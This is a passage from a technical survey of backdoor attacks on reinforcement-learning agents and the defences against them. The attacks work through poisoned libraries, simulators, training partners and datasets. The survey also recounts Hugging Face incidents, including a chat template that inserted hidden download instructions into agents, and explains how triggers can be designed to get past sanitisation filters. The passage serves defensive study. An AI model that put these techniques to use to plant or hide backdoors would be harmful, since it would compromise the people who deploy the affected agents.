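Breakout has four actions, so a random policy would take the target action 25% of the time, and the 29.9% success rate is only slightly higher. Even so, the Breakout policy lost 41% of its return when the mark appeared, and the Space Invaders policy lost 78% with a lower success rate. Some of this loss may come from the mark itself, since there are no figures for how the mark affects a policy without a backdoor.

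TrojDRL did badly on the same three games. Both attacks alter the training experience in a similar way, so the poor results probably come from that method and not from hiding the attack in the buffer. A malicious buffer handles recorded experience before the agent learns from it, which is the access that SleeperNets needs. An attacker could therefore hide a stronger attack in the buffer.

In their abstract, Vyas and colleagues say the backdoor "survives full model retraining". The paper itself adds a condition, which is that at least one compromised component stays in the training software. Three cases show how much depends on it:

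- **A user retrains with the same library.** The new weights pass through the same buffer and acquire the same backdoor.
- **A user reinstalls a clean library and retrains from scratch.** The new policy has no backdoor.
- **A user downloads a policy that someone else trained with the malicious library.** She has the weights but not the buffer, so retraining in her own software removes the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy resembles one from the weak version of TrojDRL.

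Retraining leaves the malicious library in place, and the backdoor returns only as long as the library is in use. The paper's stronger claim, that the attack withstands every defence based on retraining or fine-tuning, also assumes that the defender uses the infected code.

This route also leaves evidence that a finished policy does not, because the library contains code that tests for the trigger, and a reviewer could find it. Vyas and colleagues reply that developers seldom read such components. They cite real attacks on general software, including a malicious package that exploited the way Python's installer chooses between packages of the same name, but none of their examples involved reinforcement learning. An attacker who can run code on a training machine can also steal or destroy data directly, so he has reason to plant a backdoor mainly if his target is the machine that will later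 run the policy.

### Simulators

All the training attacks described so far change the agent's rewards or its record of experience. A simulator's developer often cannot do either, because popular robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only receive actions and return the next state, while the user's program calculates the rewards.

Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, works within this limit. On a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to what the agent observes. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the agent continue normally. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps. The physics stays the same, and the rewards correctly reflect what happens in the simulation.

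Suppose a robot can expect a return of 10 if it keeps control and 6 after a period of random actions. When the trigger appears, the target action has an expected return of 10 and every other action has 6, so the robot learns to take the target action. If that action is to accelerate, the robot learns that accelerating is harmless whenever it sees the trigger, because doing so had no consequences in the simulator. After deployment, the trigger causes the robot to physically accelerate.

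The paper proves that any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always takes the target action under the trigger and is also optimal in the original task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never the best choice, which is true of nearly any task worth training for. As with SleeperNets, the theorem covers only optimal policies, and training may not find one.

In three simulated movement tasks, with the trigger on 1% of steps, Daze had success rates of 92.4% on Half Cheetah, 94.1% on Hopper and 98.5% on Reacher. Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions reached at most 65.5% and 7.5%, even though they could change rewards. The comparison somewhat favors Daze, because its developers made the adaptations and say that better ones may be necessary. The trigger was also artificial, an extra number at the end of the observation that no real sensor would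 supply.

Daze succeeded on 97.6% to 99.9% of triggered steps in four Atari games, with the trigger on 0.3% of steps. SleeperNets reached 100% in all four when it had full control of the rewards. Clean returns under Daze differed from those of policies without a backdoor by no more than the variation between training runs.

In simulations of the two robot tasks described earlier, the success rate was 92.3% for the robot at the intersection and 93.2% for the one carrying a ball.

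A user would struggle to notice the attack during training. Robotics developers often randomly vary a simulator's physics and appearance (domain randomisation) so that policies will cope with the real world, and a few steps with random actions can look like part of this variation. In Hopper, these steps made up only 0.3% of the total. Defences that compare suspicious observations with clean ones do not help, because all of the user's data comes from the tampered simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* recommends simulators whose code the user can inspect, but notes that inspection can fail.

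### Training partners

Agents that compete or cooperate need other agents to train with, and developers often download a pretrained partner. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes SCAB, an attack in which the partner plants a backdoor in the agent being trained, using only legal moves. The attack needs no access to the developer's rewards, observations or code.

The partner normally plays to win. Occasionally it makes the trigger moves, which in these experiments means doing nothing for four steps, and observes the other agent's response. If the response matches the attacker's target actions, the partner deliberately plays badly for a while and lets the other agent score. The other agent receives these points as ordinary rewards from the environment, so it learns to respond to the trigger with the target actions.

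The abstract of *Fox in the Henhouse* reports that corrupting 3% of the training data yields a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% drop in return. In the main tests, only an LSTM playing Boxing reached both figures. The table shows returns for policies trained with PPO. A convolutional network receives only the ten most recent frames, while an LSTM also retains information from earlier ones.

| Game | Network | Trigger success rate | Return, no trigger | Return, trigger on 10% of steps | Return, trigger on 30% of steps |
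|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Convolutional | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Surround | Convolutional | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Boxing | Convolutional | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |

In Boxing, the LSTM lost 84% of its return when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger, but only 18% when the opponent spent 10%. An opponent that stands still for nearly a third of a match is fairly conspicuous. The attack works best on agents with memory and in games where success depends on watching the opponent, as it does in Boxing but hardly does in Pong.

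The 3% figure is the setting for how often the partner starts a trigger. Each trigger lasts four steps, and a spell of deliberate losing may follow, so the attack may affect more than 3% of the agent's experience.

The backdoor can also reduce clean performance. In Pong, a convolutional network trained with an honest partner scored 18.9, compared with 15.3 at the 3% setting and 12.2 at 5%. A user with only one training run would probably not recognise the drop as an attack, because scores vary between training runs.

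Further training with honest partners did little to remove the backdoor. After 128,000 more steps in Surround, the LSTM's trigger success rate had fallen from 83.2% to 69.5%, and the trigger still reduced its return from 9.4 to 3.1.

SCAB's partner, however, must track its own rewards and switch between several behaviours, which requires program code as well as a neural network. A user who accepts partners only as plain weights for a standard network would therefore block the attack in its present form.

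### Recorded datasets

Offline reinforcement learning trains on fixed logs, many of which combine data from several sources. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can alter 5% of the recorded steps but cannot influence the training itself.

Many offline algorithms make it difficult to teach a policy a harmful action by poisoning the log. CQL, one of the most cautious, assigns low values to actions that rarely occur in the log, so the trained policy tends to avoid a crude harmful action even if the attacker has attached a high reward to it. Zhao and colleagues therefore shift the recorded action slightly towards a worse one. They alter the steps whose outcomes differ most from the predictions of a model trained on the clean log, because those steps influence learning most.

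Zhao and colleagues' trigger sets one sensor reading to its 95th percentile, a high but normal value, and leaves the others unchanged. They choose a reading that usually rises and falls with others, so each number looks ordinary but the combination is rare. A check that tests each reading separately will miss the trigger. A check of how the readings vary together might find it, but they don't test one.

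The table shows the average returns of policies trained with CQL on three simulated walking and running tasks.

| Trigger appears | Walker2d | Half Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,430 | 4,726 | 1,941 |
| Every 50 steps | 3,176 | 4,266 | 1,930 |
| Every 20 steps | 3,166 | 3,669 | 1,377 |
| Every 10 steps | 452 | 2,873 | 33 |

On Walker2d, the attack cut the return by 87% when the trigger appeared every ten steps, but by only 8% when it appeared every twenty. Apparently the walker can recover from occasional wrong actions but not from frequent ones. An attacker would have to falsify the sensor repeatedly to do serious damage. On Half Cheetah, even twenty consecutive triggered steps reduced the return by less than 8%.

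Most of the fall in return on Walker2d comes from choosing influential steps to alter. When Zhao and colleagues altered randomly chosen steps instead, the same trigger every ten steps left the policy with a return of 2,972.

Altering more data does not always help the attacker. With 10% of the data altered, the clean return on Hopper fell to 937, less than half its usual level, and a user would probably discard such a policy. *BAFFLE*, an earlier attack that also altered 10%, had a similarly low clean return on Hopper of 951.

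### The routes compared

All of the results below come from simulated tasks.

| Route | Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Result | Does retraining from scratch remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited weights (InfrectroRL) | A finished policy that the attacker alters and uploads again | The policy file | 99.25% to 100% attack success on six Atari games | Yes |
| Training library (TrojanentRL) | The rollout buffer | Code that the user installs | 23% to 100% attack success on the same games | Only with a clean library |
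| Simulator (Daze) | The environment the user trains in | The simulator's code, but not the rewards | 92% to 99% attack success on three movement tasks, 98% to 100% on four Atari games | Only in a clean simulator |
| Training partner (SCAB) | A downloaded opponent or teammate | The partner's own moves | 31% to 91% trigger success and up to 92% loss of return in the main tests on three Atari games | Only without the malicious partner |
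| Dataset (CS-GBA) | A shared log of experience | 5% of the recorded steps | Up to 98% loss of return with a trigger every ten steps | Only with clean data |

Each paper stresses how little access its attack requires, but counts only the access needed to plant the backdoor. The attacker also has to present the trigger to the deployed agent. This is easier with SCAB, where any opponent can make the trigger moves, than with CS-GBA, where someone has to control a sensor inside the machine.

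### Signatures, provenance records and scans

To sign a policy file, a publisher computes a short code from it and processes the code with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. A checksum on a download page can't prove this, because an intruder who replaces the file can replace the checksum too.

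Signatures are most useful against edited weights. If an attacker replaces an honest publisher's policy with a version backdoored with InfrectroRL, the signature check fails. But if the attacker uploads that version under a similar name and signs it with his own key, the check succeeds, so the user is protected only if she knows whose signature to expect. Signatures don't help if the publisher is the attacker, because they only show that the policy hasn't changed since it was signed.

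A provenance record lists what was used to make a file, such as the training code, libraries, simulator, dataset and machine. Vyas and colleagues call for such tracking in reinforcement learning, along with supply-chain integrity checks. The records are most useful after someone discovers a malicious component. If a simulator turns out to contain Daze, they show which policies were trained in it. They also let outsiders read the training code, where a backdoor is easier to find than in the weights.

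An accurate training record does not rule out a backdoor. For a policy trained with Daze, the record would correctly name the malicious simulator, which would alarm nobody until the simulator had a bad reputation. If the publisher writes the record, users have only the publisher's word that it is accurate. An independent training service could confirm which inputs it used, but not whether they were malicious. A user could try to check the record by repeating the training, but two runs rarely produce identical weights.

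A clean repository scan means that the scanner found none of the malicious code patterns it checks for. Scanning can help against a malicious library or a training partner that contains code, but it cannot show that the weights are free of backdoors.

All three measures are worth having because they stop impostors and make infections traceable. But they cannot show that a publisher is honest, which is what the user of a downloaded policy most needs to know.

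### Incidents at model repositories

Attackers use model repositories mostly to spread ordinary malware, as with the two malicious packages that CyberScoop reported in early 2025. A larger case followed in May 2026, when someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal data in text, and published a fake version on Hugging Face. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake reached first place on the platform's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Investigators suspect that the attackers inflated this number to gain users' trust. Users who followed the instructions ran a script that installed a program to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

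Users who checked for OpenAI's signature would have detected the fake, if OpenAI had signed the original. Popularity was not a reliable sign of authenticity, since the attackers could apparently manufacture it.

In July 2026, intruders got into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system and says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. An intruder with write access to those files could replace clean policies with backdoored ones. Signatures would reveal the change if publishers kept their private signing keys elsewhere.

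Scanning missed at least one malicious upload in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises research by the security company JFrog on a fake language model that contained a program for stealing credentials. Five hours after that model was uploaded, the same account uploaded another malicious model under a new name, and Hugging Face displayed no warning on it. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

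The case most similar to a backdoored agent became public in the same month. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads in total. The word "Victims" in the title slightly overstates the result, because one person can download a model several times.

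Three of the five models came from one account and targeted agents that can run commands on a computer. These three contained a manipulated chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before the model reads it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the trigger was the words "What is". When a user typed them, the template added a hidden instruction to download and run a script.

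These models share the basic pattern of a backdoored policy, but the trigger was in readable template code rather than in the weights, so a scan could find it. The trigger was also poor by IARPA's standard because users often type those words.

The other two models show the limits of signing. Their publisher hid a program for controlling Windows computers in the model files and later changed the chat templates so that the models would ask users to run it. He made the change himself, so he could have validly signed the new version.

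None of these cases involved a reinforcement-learning policy or a trigger hidden in a model's weights, but someone may still have used a backdoored policy without being noticed. Düzgün looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so his count of five does not cover backdoors in weights, and a backdoored policy would behave normally in its user's tests. Attackers may have had little reason to build one so far, since most public policies trained purely by reinforcement learning play games, while stolen passwords can be sold immediately.

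## Filtering observations before the policy sees them

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in the policy's observations. A user who cannot retrain a policy and does not trust its publisher can therefore try to remove triggers from the observations, which researchers call sanitisation. The user leaves the weights unchanged and puts a filter between the sensors and the policy. The filter treats every observation the same way, so the user does not need to know whether there is a backdoor or what its trigger looks like.

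Bharti and colleagues proposed a filter of this kind and proved a guarantee for it. Chen and colleagues compare their method, Plan2Cleanse, with eight earlier defences. Of those eight, the filter is the only one designed for reinforcement learning that needs no access to the policy's weights, though it does need clean data.

### How the filter works

The filter relies on the fact that clean observations do not vary in every possible way. Some pixels never change, and some sensors always move together. The method has five steps:

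1. The user runs the suspect policy in a trusted environment, where nobody can show it the trigger, and records n observations. For a car, this could be an enclosed test track. Each observation comes from a different episode, so that the observations are independent.
2. The user computes the covariance matrix of these observations. If an observation consists of D numbers, this is a D × D table of how much each number varies and how each pair varies together.
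3. A standard calculation splits the matrix into D perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … and gives the variance λ₁, λ₂, … of the clean observations along each, from largest to smallest.
4. The user keeps the first d directions, which make up the safe subspace, and discards the rest.
5. After deployment, the filter projects every observation onto the safe subspace and passes the result to the policy.

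The projection measures how far the observation extends along each direction kept, and rebuilds the observation from those parts alone:

P(s) = (u₁ · s)u₁ + … + (u_d · s)u_d

In the toy task, the second reading is always zero in clean play, so the filter keeps the agent's position and sets the second reading to zero. Suppose the fork is at position 0 and the attacker raises the second reading by 4. The triggered observation is (0, 4), and the filter turns it back into (0, 0). The agent then goes left as usual.

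The directions can combine several sensors. For example, if a car has two speed sensors that always agree, its clean observations look like (20, 20) or (50, 50). These vary only along the direction in which both readings change equally, and projecting onto it replaces each reading with the average of the two. If the car is moving at 50 and an attacker raises one reading by 4 and lowers the other by 4, the filter turns (54, 46) back into (50, 50), which removes the trigger. If the attacker raises only the first reading, by 8, the filter turns (58, 50) into (54, 54). The backdoor stays dormant because that is an ordinary observation, but the car now misjudges its speed.

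### The theorem

The guarantee compares two returns. One is V*, the best possible return in the clean environment, and the other is the return of the filtered policy in the triggered environment. Bharti and colleagues assume the following:

- The policy is optimal whenever the trigger is absent, and it is smooth (L-Lipschitz).
- The trigger points only in discarded directions, and triggered observations have an average length of at most B.
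- Clean observations have a limited range in the discarded directions, and extreme values are rare. A constant K measures how rare.
- The user knows the right d, and there is a gap g = λ_d − λ_{d+1} between the smallest variance kept and the largest one discarded.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V* − V(filtered, triggered) ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

provided that the number of clean observations satisfies

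n ≥ C · d · B² · L² · K⁴ · λ₁² · (D + log(2/δ)) / (g² · (1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

where C is a fixed constant. The user chooses the tolerated error ε and the tolerated risk of failure δ.

The proof splits the loss into three parts.

Even without a trigger, the filter's projection removes a little of each clean observation. The removed part has a typical length of √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D), and smoothness limits the change in the action probabilities to L times that length. A wrong action can reduce the return by at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. The error can recur at every step, which contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

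The projection P is linear, so for a clean observation s and a trigger f, P(s + f) = P(s) + P(f). If the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions, P(f) = 0 and the policy receives the same input as it would without the trigger. The trigger's part of the loss is then zero, however large the trigger is.

The user estimates the safe subspace from n observations, so the estimate is slightly tilted relative to the true subspace. The filter therefore lets some of the trigger through and removes some useful information. The damage is at most BL/(1 − γ)² times the tilt. The tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many observations.

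### What the guarantee requires in practice

The abstract gives the required number of observations as O(D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)). This omits d, B, L, K and the ratio λ₁/g, all of which can be large. If the observations vary a million times as much along the strongest direction as along the weakest one kept, λ₁/g is at least a million, and the full bound includes the square of this ratio.

The number of observations needed rises steeply with the discount factor γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces 1 − γ from 0.1 to 0.01, and because the requirement depends on the fourth power of 1 − γ, it grows by a factor of 10,000. That figure assumes the user tolerates the same absolute loss in both cases, but the largest possible return also rises, from 10 to 100. A user who tolerates the same percentage loss needs 100 times as many observations.

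For a task the size of Breakout, D = 28,224 and d is about 20,000, so their product is about 560 million. With γ = 0.99, a tolerated loss of 10 out of 100 and every remaining factor set to 1, the bound requires more than 500 trillion observations. The experiments succeeded with tens of thousands, so the theorem explains why the method can work but does not guarantee that it will at any sample size a user could reach.

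More data cannot reduce the first term of the inequality. No policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the term is informative only if

L · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) < 1 − γ

At γ = 0.99 and L = 4, the discarded part of a clean observation must have a typical length below 0.0025. In Breakout, changing one pixel in one image by a single grey level alters the observation by 0.0039. The filter can therefore discard only directions in which clean observations hardly vary.

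### Tests on Boxing and Breakout

Bharti and colleagues trained two backdoored Atari policies and then tried to sanitise them by keeping every direction whose estimated variance was at least 10⁻¹⁰.

| | Boxing | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 32 bytes of game memory | Four images, 28,224 numbers |
| Trigger | An unused byte set to 255 | A 6 × 6 patch in the top left |
| Behaviour under the trigger | Moves close to the opponent and doesn't fight back | Stands still |
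| Directions kept | 24 | About 20,000 |
| Clean observations in the main test | 1 to 24 | 2,048 to 36,864 |

In both games, the filtered policy's score in the triggered environment rose with the number of clean observations until it matched the unfiltered policy's score without the trigger. Scores are averages over four trials of five episodes each. Both triggers suited the method well. The unused byte, for example, is always zero in clean play, so it lies entirely in the directions the filter discards.

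The user has to choose d, the number of directions to keep. Keeping too few removes information the policy needs, and keeping too many can let the trigger through. In both games the variances dropped sharply, after 24 directions in Boxing and near 20,000 in Breakout, and the researchers set d there. A user who cannot test against the real trigger would have to trust that such a drop exists and gives the right value of d.

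The abstract describes the clean data as a "small number of interactions", which is fair for Boxing. But in Breakout, the user needs at least 20,000 observations to keep 20,000 directions, because n observations cannot span more than n directions.

The time needed to collect these observations depends on how the user samples them. The theorem requires one observation per episode, so 32,768 one-minute test drives would take almost 23 days without a break. Bharti and colleagues found that roughly twice as many correlated observations also worked. If these can be consecutive, a robot that records ten per second would collect them in under two hours, although the theorem would no longer apply. Both samples are tiny compared with the 80 million training states in Kiourti and colleagues' Atari experiments.

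The method is also slow. The one-time calculation grows with D³, and the work of filtering each observation grows with D², which for Breakout means about 800 million multiplications per step. When Vyas and colleagues ran the method on Breakout, it took several days, longer than training the agent had. The filter is meant for users who lack the resources to train an agent themselves, so this undermines the main reason for using it, at least for image tasks of this size.

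The filter also removes ordinary things that were missing from the clean runs. If a user collects all the observations in dry weather, the filter may distort snow as much as it would a trigger.

### Triggers that survive projection

The main objection is that filtering relies on the trigger lying in the discarded directions, and the attacker, who designs the trigger, has no reason to put it there.

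Vyas and colleagues tested this with the missing tile in the Breakout wall. They first confirmed that the filter removed a plain white square in the corner of the screen. With the missing tile, the agent's score stayed low at every sample size they tried. They then varied the number of directions kept, up to 28,000, using 32,768 clean observations. The score improved slightly when they kept more than 25,000 directions, but it never recovered.

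The corner of the screen never changes in clean play, so the filter can discard the directions that represent changes there. But tiles disappear throughout a normal game, so the filter has to keep the directions in which their pixels vary for the policy to see the wall properly. The missing-tile trigger lies in those same directions and passes through the filter.

This particular gap practically never occurs in a real game, but that does not help the filter, because the safe subspace contains every combination of the features that vary, including combinations that never happen. Suppose a machine has two warning lights, each off (0) or on (1), which never come on together in clean operation. The clean observations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). They vary in two directions, so the filter keeps both, and an attacker can use (1, 1) as a trigger.

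This does not refute the theorem, because the missing tile violates one of its assumptions. Bharti and colleagues name that assumption as a limitation for future work to address. But the guarantee therefore covers only attackers who choose a trigger the filter can remove. The test covers one trigger in one game, but the argument applies to any linear filter. Because of this result, Vyas and colleagues looked for triggers in the network's activations instead.

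Other attack papers report similar failures:

- Cui and colleagues found that the filter did not stop their tuned trigger in BadRL. They attribute this to the trigger's small size, but a small trigger in the discarded directions would vanish just as completely as a large one. A more likely explanation is that tuning the trigger to the game moved part of it into the safe subspace.
- *TooBadRL* (2025), which also optimises the trigger, reports that the filter lowered its measure of attack performance by less than 6% in each of four control tasks. One of them was Pendulum, whose observations consist of only three numbers. All three vary in normal operation, so there is little for a filter to discard.

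Rathbun and colleagues point out that such a filter's effectiveness depends on the trigger, while attacks such as Q-Incept work with any trigger. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore design a trigger that evades it. Chen and colleagues note in their comparison that these filters also can't catch triggers that consist of another agent's moves. An opponent who stands still, for example, produces ordinary observations.

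### Controllers for radio networks

The method looks much better in *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026). Open RAN is a way of building mobile phone networks from different suppliers' parts, and it lets operators buy control programs from outside vendors. These programs make decisions, such as how to share out radio capacity, every 10 milliseconds to one second. An operator may receive a program as a closed file that it can't inspect or retrain, and the filter was designed for this situation.

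The controller in the study receives eight measurements, such as data rates, error rates and signal strength, over the last 20 time steps. The filter keeps 20 directions of this 160-dimensional input. The measurements come from a public dataset recorded on a network testbed. Uddin and colleagues adapted four attacks to this task: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. Under attack, the return fell from about 0.17 to around −4.7 in most cases. With the filter, the return recovered to within 0.05 of its clean level for all four attacks. Recovery was still complete when the researchers estimated the safe subspace from only 8 clean states instead of 2,048.

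The triggers here were of a different kind from those in the Breakout experiment, so this result need not contradict that one. Uddin and colleagues started with a change that made the network appear to have lower data rates and more errors. They removed the part that lay in the safe subspace and used the rest as the trigger. The filter was bound to remove such a trigger, so the full recovery mostly confirms the second part of the proof.

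They also tested the complete change, without removing anything, and here the filter failed against three of the four attacks. To explain the differences, they measured how much of each trigger lay in the discarded directions:

η = (length of the trigger's part in the discarded directions) / (length of the whole trigger)

When the attacker in the earlier example raises one speed sensor by 8, η is about 0.71. The part the filter removes and the part that survives are perpendicular, so the squares of their lengths, rather than the lengths themselves, add up to 1. The third column below is calculated from the second using this relationship.

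| Attack | η | Length that survives the filter | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0% |

Uddin and colleagues conclude that η alone predicts recovery. The order of the four attacks fits this, but four is a small sample, and the attacks differ in other ways too. BadRL, for example, did only about half as much damage as the others before filtering. The figure for SleeperNets is also uncertain, since another comparison in the same paper gives 7.5%. And an operator cannot calculate η without knowing the trigger, so it can be used to explain a result afterwards but not to predict whether the filter will work.

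Eight clean states, measured from their average, span at most seven directions, so the filter must have discarded nearly all the detail in the measurements. This did no harm because the controller has only two actions, one normal and one harmful, and the normal one is always right, so the policy needs very little information. A Breakout policy needs more because the right move depends on exactly where the ball is.

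The damage was equally simple, since almost all of it came from a fixed penalty that the researchers attached to the harmful action. Without the penalty, the attacked controller's return was −0.16. The result of 8 clean states therefore doesn't indicate how many clean states a controller with real choices would need.

Radio measurements suit the filter because they are closely linked. Data rates fall and error rates rise as the signal gets worse, so the 160 numbers vary mainly along a few directions. The filter therefore removes most of a trigger that falsifies a few readings without adjusting the others, as BadRL's small patch of altered readings does. But if an attacker imitates a natural drop in signal quality across all the measurements, most of the trigger stays in the safe subspace.

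The filter can fail if the supposedly clean data is contaminated. When Uddin and colleagues repeated the calculation with 10% of the data contaminated by the attacker, the filter still removed triggers that lay wholly in the discarded directions. But recovery from BadRL's unrestricted trigger fell from 99.9% to 0%, because the contaminated data made the trigger's direction look like normal variation.

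An autoencoder, a more flexible filter than projection, did better. It is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Projection is the special case in which both steps are linear. An autoencoder trained on clean measurements can learn which combinations occur, so in the warning-light example it could learn that the two lights are never on together. In the radio task, it recovered between 94.7% and 100% of the lost return against all four unrestricted triggers. However, that task has only one right action, no attacker designed a trigger to evade the autoencoder, and the theorem does not cover autoencoders.

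### Predicting the clean observation

Projection ignores the agent's recent actions. A second approach uses them to predict what the agent should observe now, and gives the policy that prediction if the actual observation looks wrong.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) proposed such a method in *Recover Triggered States*. The user runs the suspect policy in a clean environment and trains a second network to predict each observation from the previous observation and action. Training this network took 50,000 recorded steps for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After deployment, the defence compares each observation with the prediction. If the distance between them exceeds a threshold, the policy receives the prediction instead.

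An accurate prediction is not always enough, because a policy can react very differently to two observations that are almost the same. The researchers therefore trained the network to minimise the sum of two errors:

‖s − ŝ‖ + ‖a − π†(ŝ)‖

Here s is the real observation, ŝ the predicted one and a the action the policy took on the real one. The second term rewards predictions that lead the policy to the same action. For one of the two policies tested, adding this term raised the average error in the observation from 0.17 to 0.31 but reduced the error in the action from 0.35 to 0.08.

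The table gives average scores for both policies, which came from different stages of training. The trigger appeared every 20 steps and lasted one or two steps.

| | Policy after 500,000 steps | Policy after 800,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 1,523 | 2,994 |
| One step, no defence | 1,247 | 998 |
| One step, plain prediction | 1,526 | 2,214 |
| One step, with the action term | 1,516 | 3,113 |
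| Two steps, no defence | 112 | 64 |
| Two steps, plain prediction | 113 | 679 |
| Two steps, with the action term | 1,341 | 3,085 |

The action term made little difference against a single triggered step on the earlier policy, but it was essential against two. The abstract reports a 1.41% loss of reward under attack. That figure appears to be an average over all four cases, including two where the reward was higher than without a trigger. The loss was 12% in the worst case, which was the earlier policy with two triggered steps in a row.

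Unlike projection, this method does not require the trigger to lie in particular directions. A Breakout tile that vanishes while the ball is somewhere else would not match an accurate prediction of the next image, so the method could in principle catch the trigger that gets past the projection filter. But a single tile changes few pixels, and Chen, Gong and colleagues expect comparing images directly to be difficult. They suggest comparing the policy's actions on the predicted and actual images instead. They tested the method only on Hopper, whose observations are not images.

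An attacker can also exploit the threshold. It has to be higher than the ordinary prediction error, or the defence would keep replacing good observations, so any trigger that changes the observation by less than the threshold reaches the policy. The method also suits environments with predictable physics. On a busy street, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van would differ from the prediction as much as a trigger does, and replacing that observation would be dangerous.

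Long triggers are even harder to handle because the network receives no clean observations while the trigger lasts. It must base each prediction on the previous one, so errors accumulate. The tests cover at most two triggered steps in a row, but a printed patch on the floor could stay in a robot's view for many more.

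## Inspecting a policy before it is deployed

A user can examine a policy once, before deployment, and then reject or repair it, whereas a filter has to process every observation for as long as the policy runs. The user has the policy, a clean environment and plenty of time, but does not know what the trigger looks like.

Inspectors cannot find a backdoor's trigger by guessing. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels with 256 grey levels has 256⁹ = 2⁷² possible settings, or about 4.7 × 10²¹. Trying them all at one position on the screen would take about 150 billion years at a thousand guesses per second.

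A policy usually responds to many patches that resemble the trigger, and the user needs to find only one of them. If the trigger is mid-grey and works as long as every pixel is within 32 grey levels of the right value, about one random patch in 230,000 activates the backdoor, and the search takes about four minutes on average. If every pixel has to be within 8 levels, about one patch in 40 billion works, and the search takes more than a year. With a 6 × 6 patch, fewer than one in 10²¹ activates the backdoor, even at the wider tolerance.

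Trigger inversion makes the search manageable by using the model's responses to guide it. It starts with an arbitrary pattern and repeatedly changes it to strengthen the response. For a classifier, that response is a wrong label. A policy has no correct labels, so researchers have instead optimised the return that the agent actually earns or the return that its own value network predicts.

### Searching for an opponent's trigger moves

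*PolicyCleanse* uses the actual return. It applies to two-player games where the trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves, as in *BACKDOORL*. The tester trains a new opponent against the suspect agent, whose weights stay fixed. Each attempt has two phases:

1. The opponent makes a set number of moves, 10 in the humanoid games and 40 in the game with four-legged ants. On each step, it receives the suspect agent's reward with the sign reversed.
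2. The opponent stays passive for 50 steps while the tester adds up the suspect agent's rewards. If the total is abnormally low, the opponent receives a bonus of 1,000. Otherwise it receives a penalty of 1,000.

The pause is necessary because a triggered agent's rewards became clearly lower only after about 40 steps. It also helps to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary defeat, since an agent that collapses while its opponent is passive has not been outplayed.

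For humanoids, the sign of a backdoor is that the agent falls over. For ants, the tester needs a threshold. Let R be the agent's total reward over the 50 steps with the sign reversed, so that a high R means a bad result. The tester records R in 500 runs against a passive opponent and sets the threshold at

T = median(R) + 4 · 1.4826 · median(|R − median(R)|)

The last factor is the typical distance of a run from the median, and 1.4826 converts it to a standard deviation if the results follow a bell curve. A result counts as a trigger only if it is at least about four standard deviations worse than normal. The baseline comes from the suspect agent itself, so the tester does not need other agents for comparison. However, the number of moves in the first phase came partly from experiments on a separate set of backdoored agents.

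The tests covered 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and body type, and each backdoored agent had its own random trigger. Each search used one random starting situation and often failed. The lowest success rates were 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. No search found a trigger in a clean agent, so the tester can repeat the search from other starting situations and treat one success as proof of a backdoor. At a success rate of 11.6%, 25 independent searches have a 95% chance of finding the trigger. Across 500 starting situations, the method classified every agent correctly.

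*PolicyCleanse* also reports that three starting situations were enough to catch every backdoored agent. But three searches at a success rate of 11.6%, among the lowest, would catch only about 31% of them, so the claim probably refers to agents that were easier to trigger. The hardest ones responded to the trigger by moving randomly or standing still, and the damage was harder to see because they lost less often than agents trained to lose quickly. Detection was very easy in Sumo because the backdoored humanoids were likely to fall at any unusual movement, even one by an untrained opponent.

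A search of 2,500 training rounds took about six hours on a consumer graphics card, and the first trigger usually appeared within two and a half hours. The tester needs the environment and its rewards but not the agent's weights. The method's main limitation is that it looks only for triggers made of opponents' moves, so it would not find a patch in an image. The paper also acknowledges that attackers can weaken the method by adapting to it, but argues that this would make their backdoors less effective and easier to notice.

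### Using the policy's own predictions

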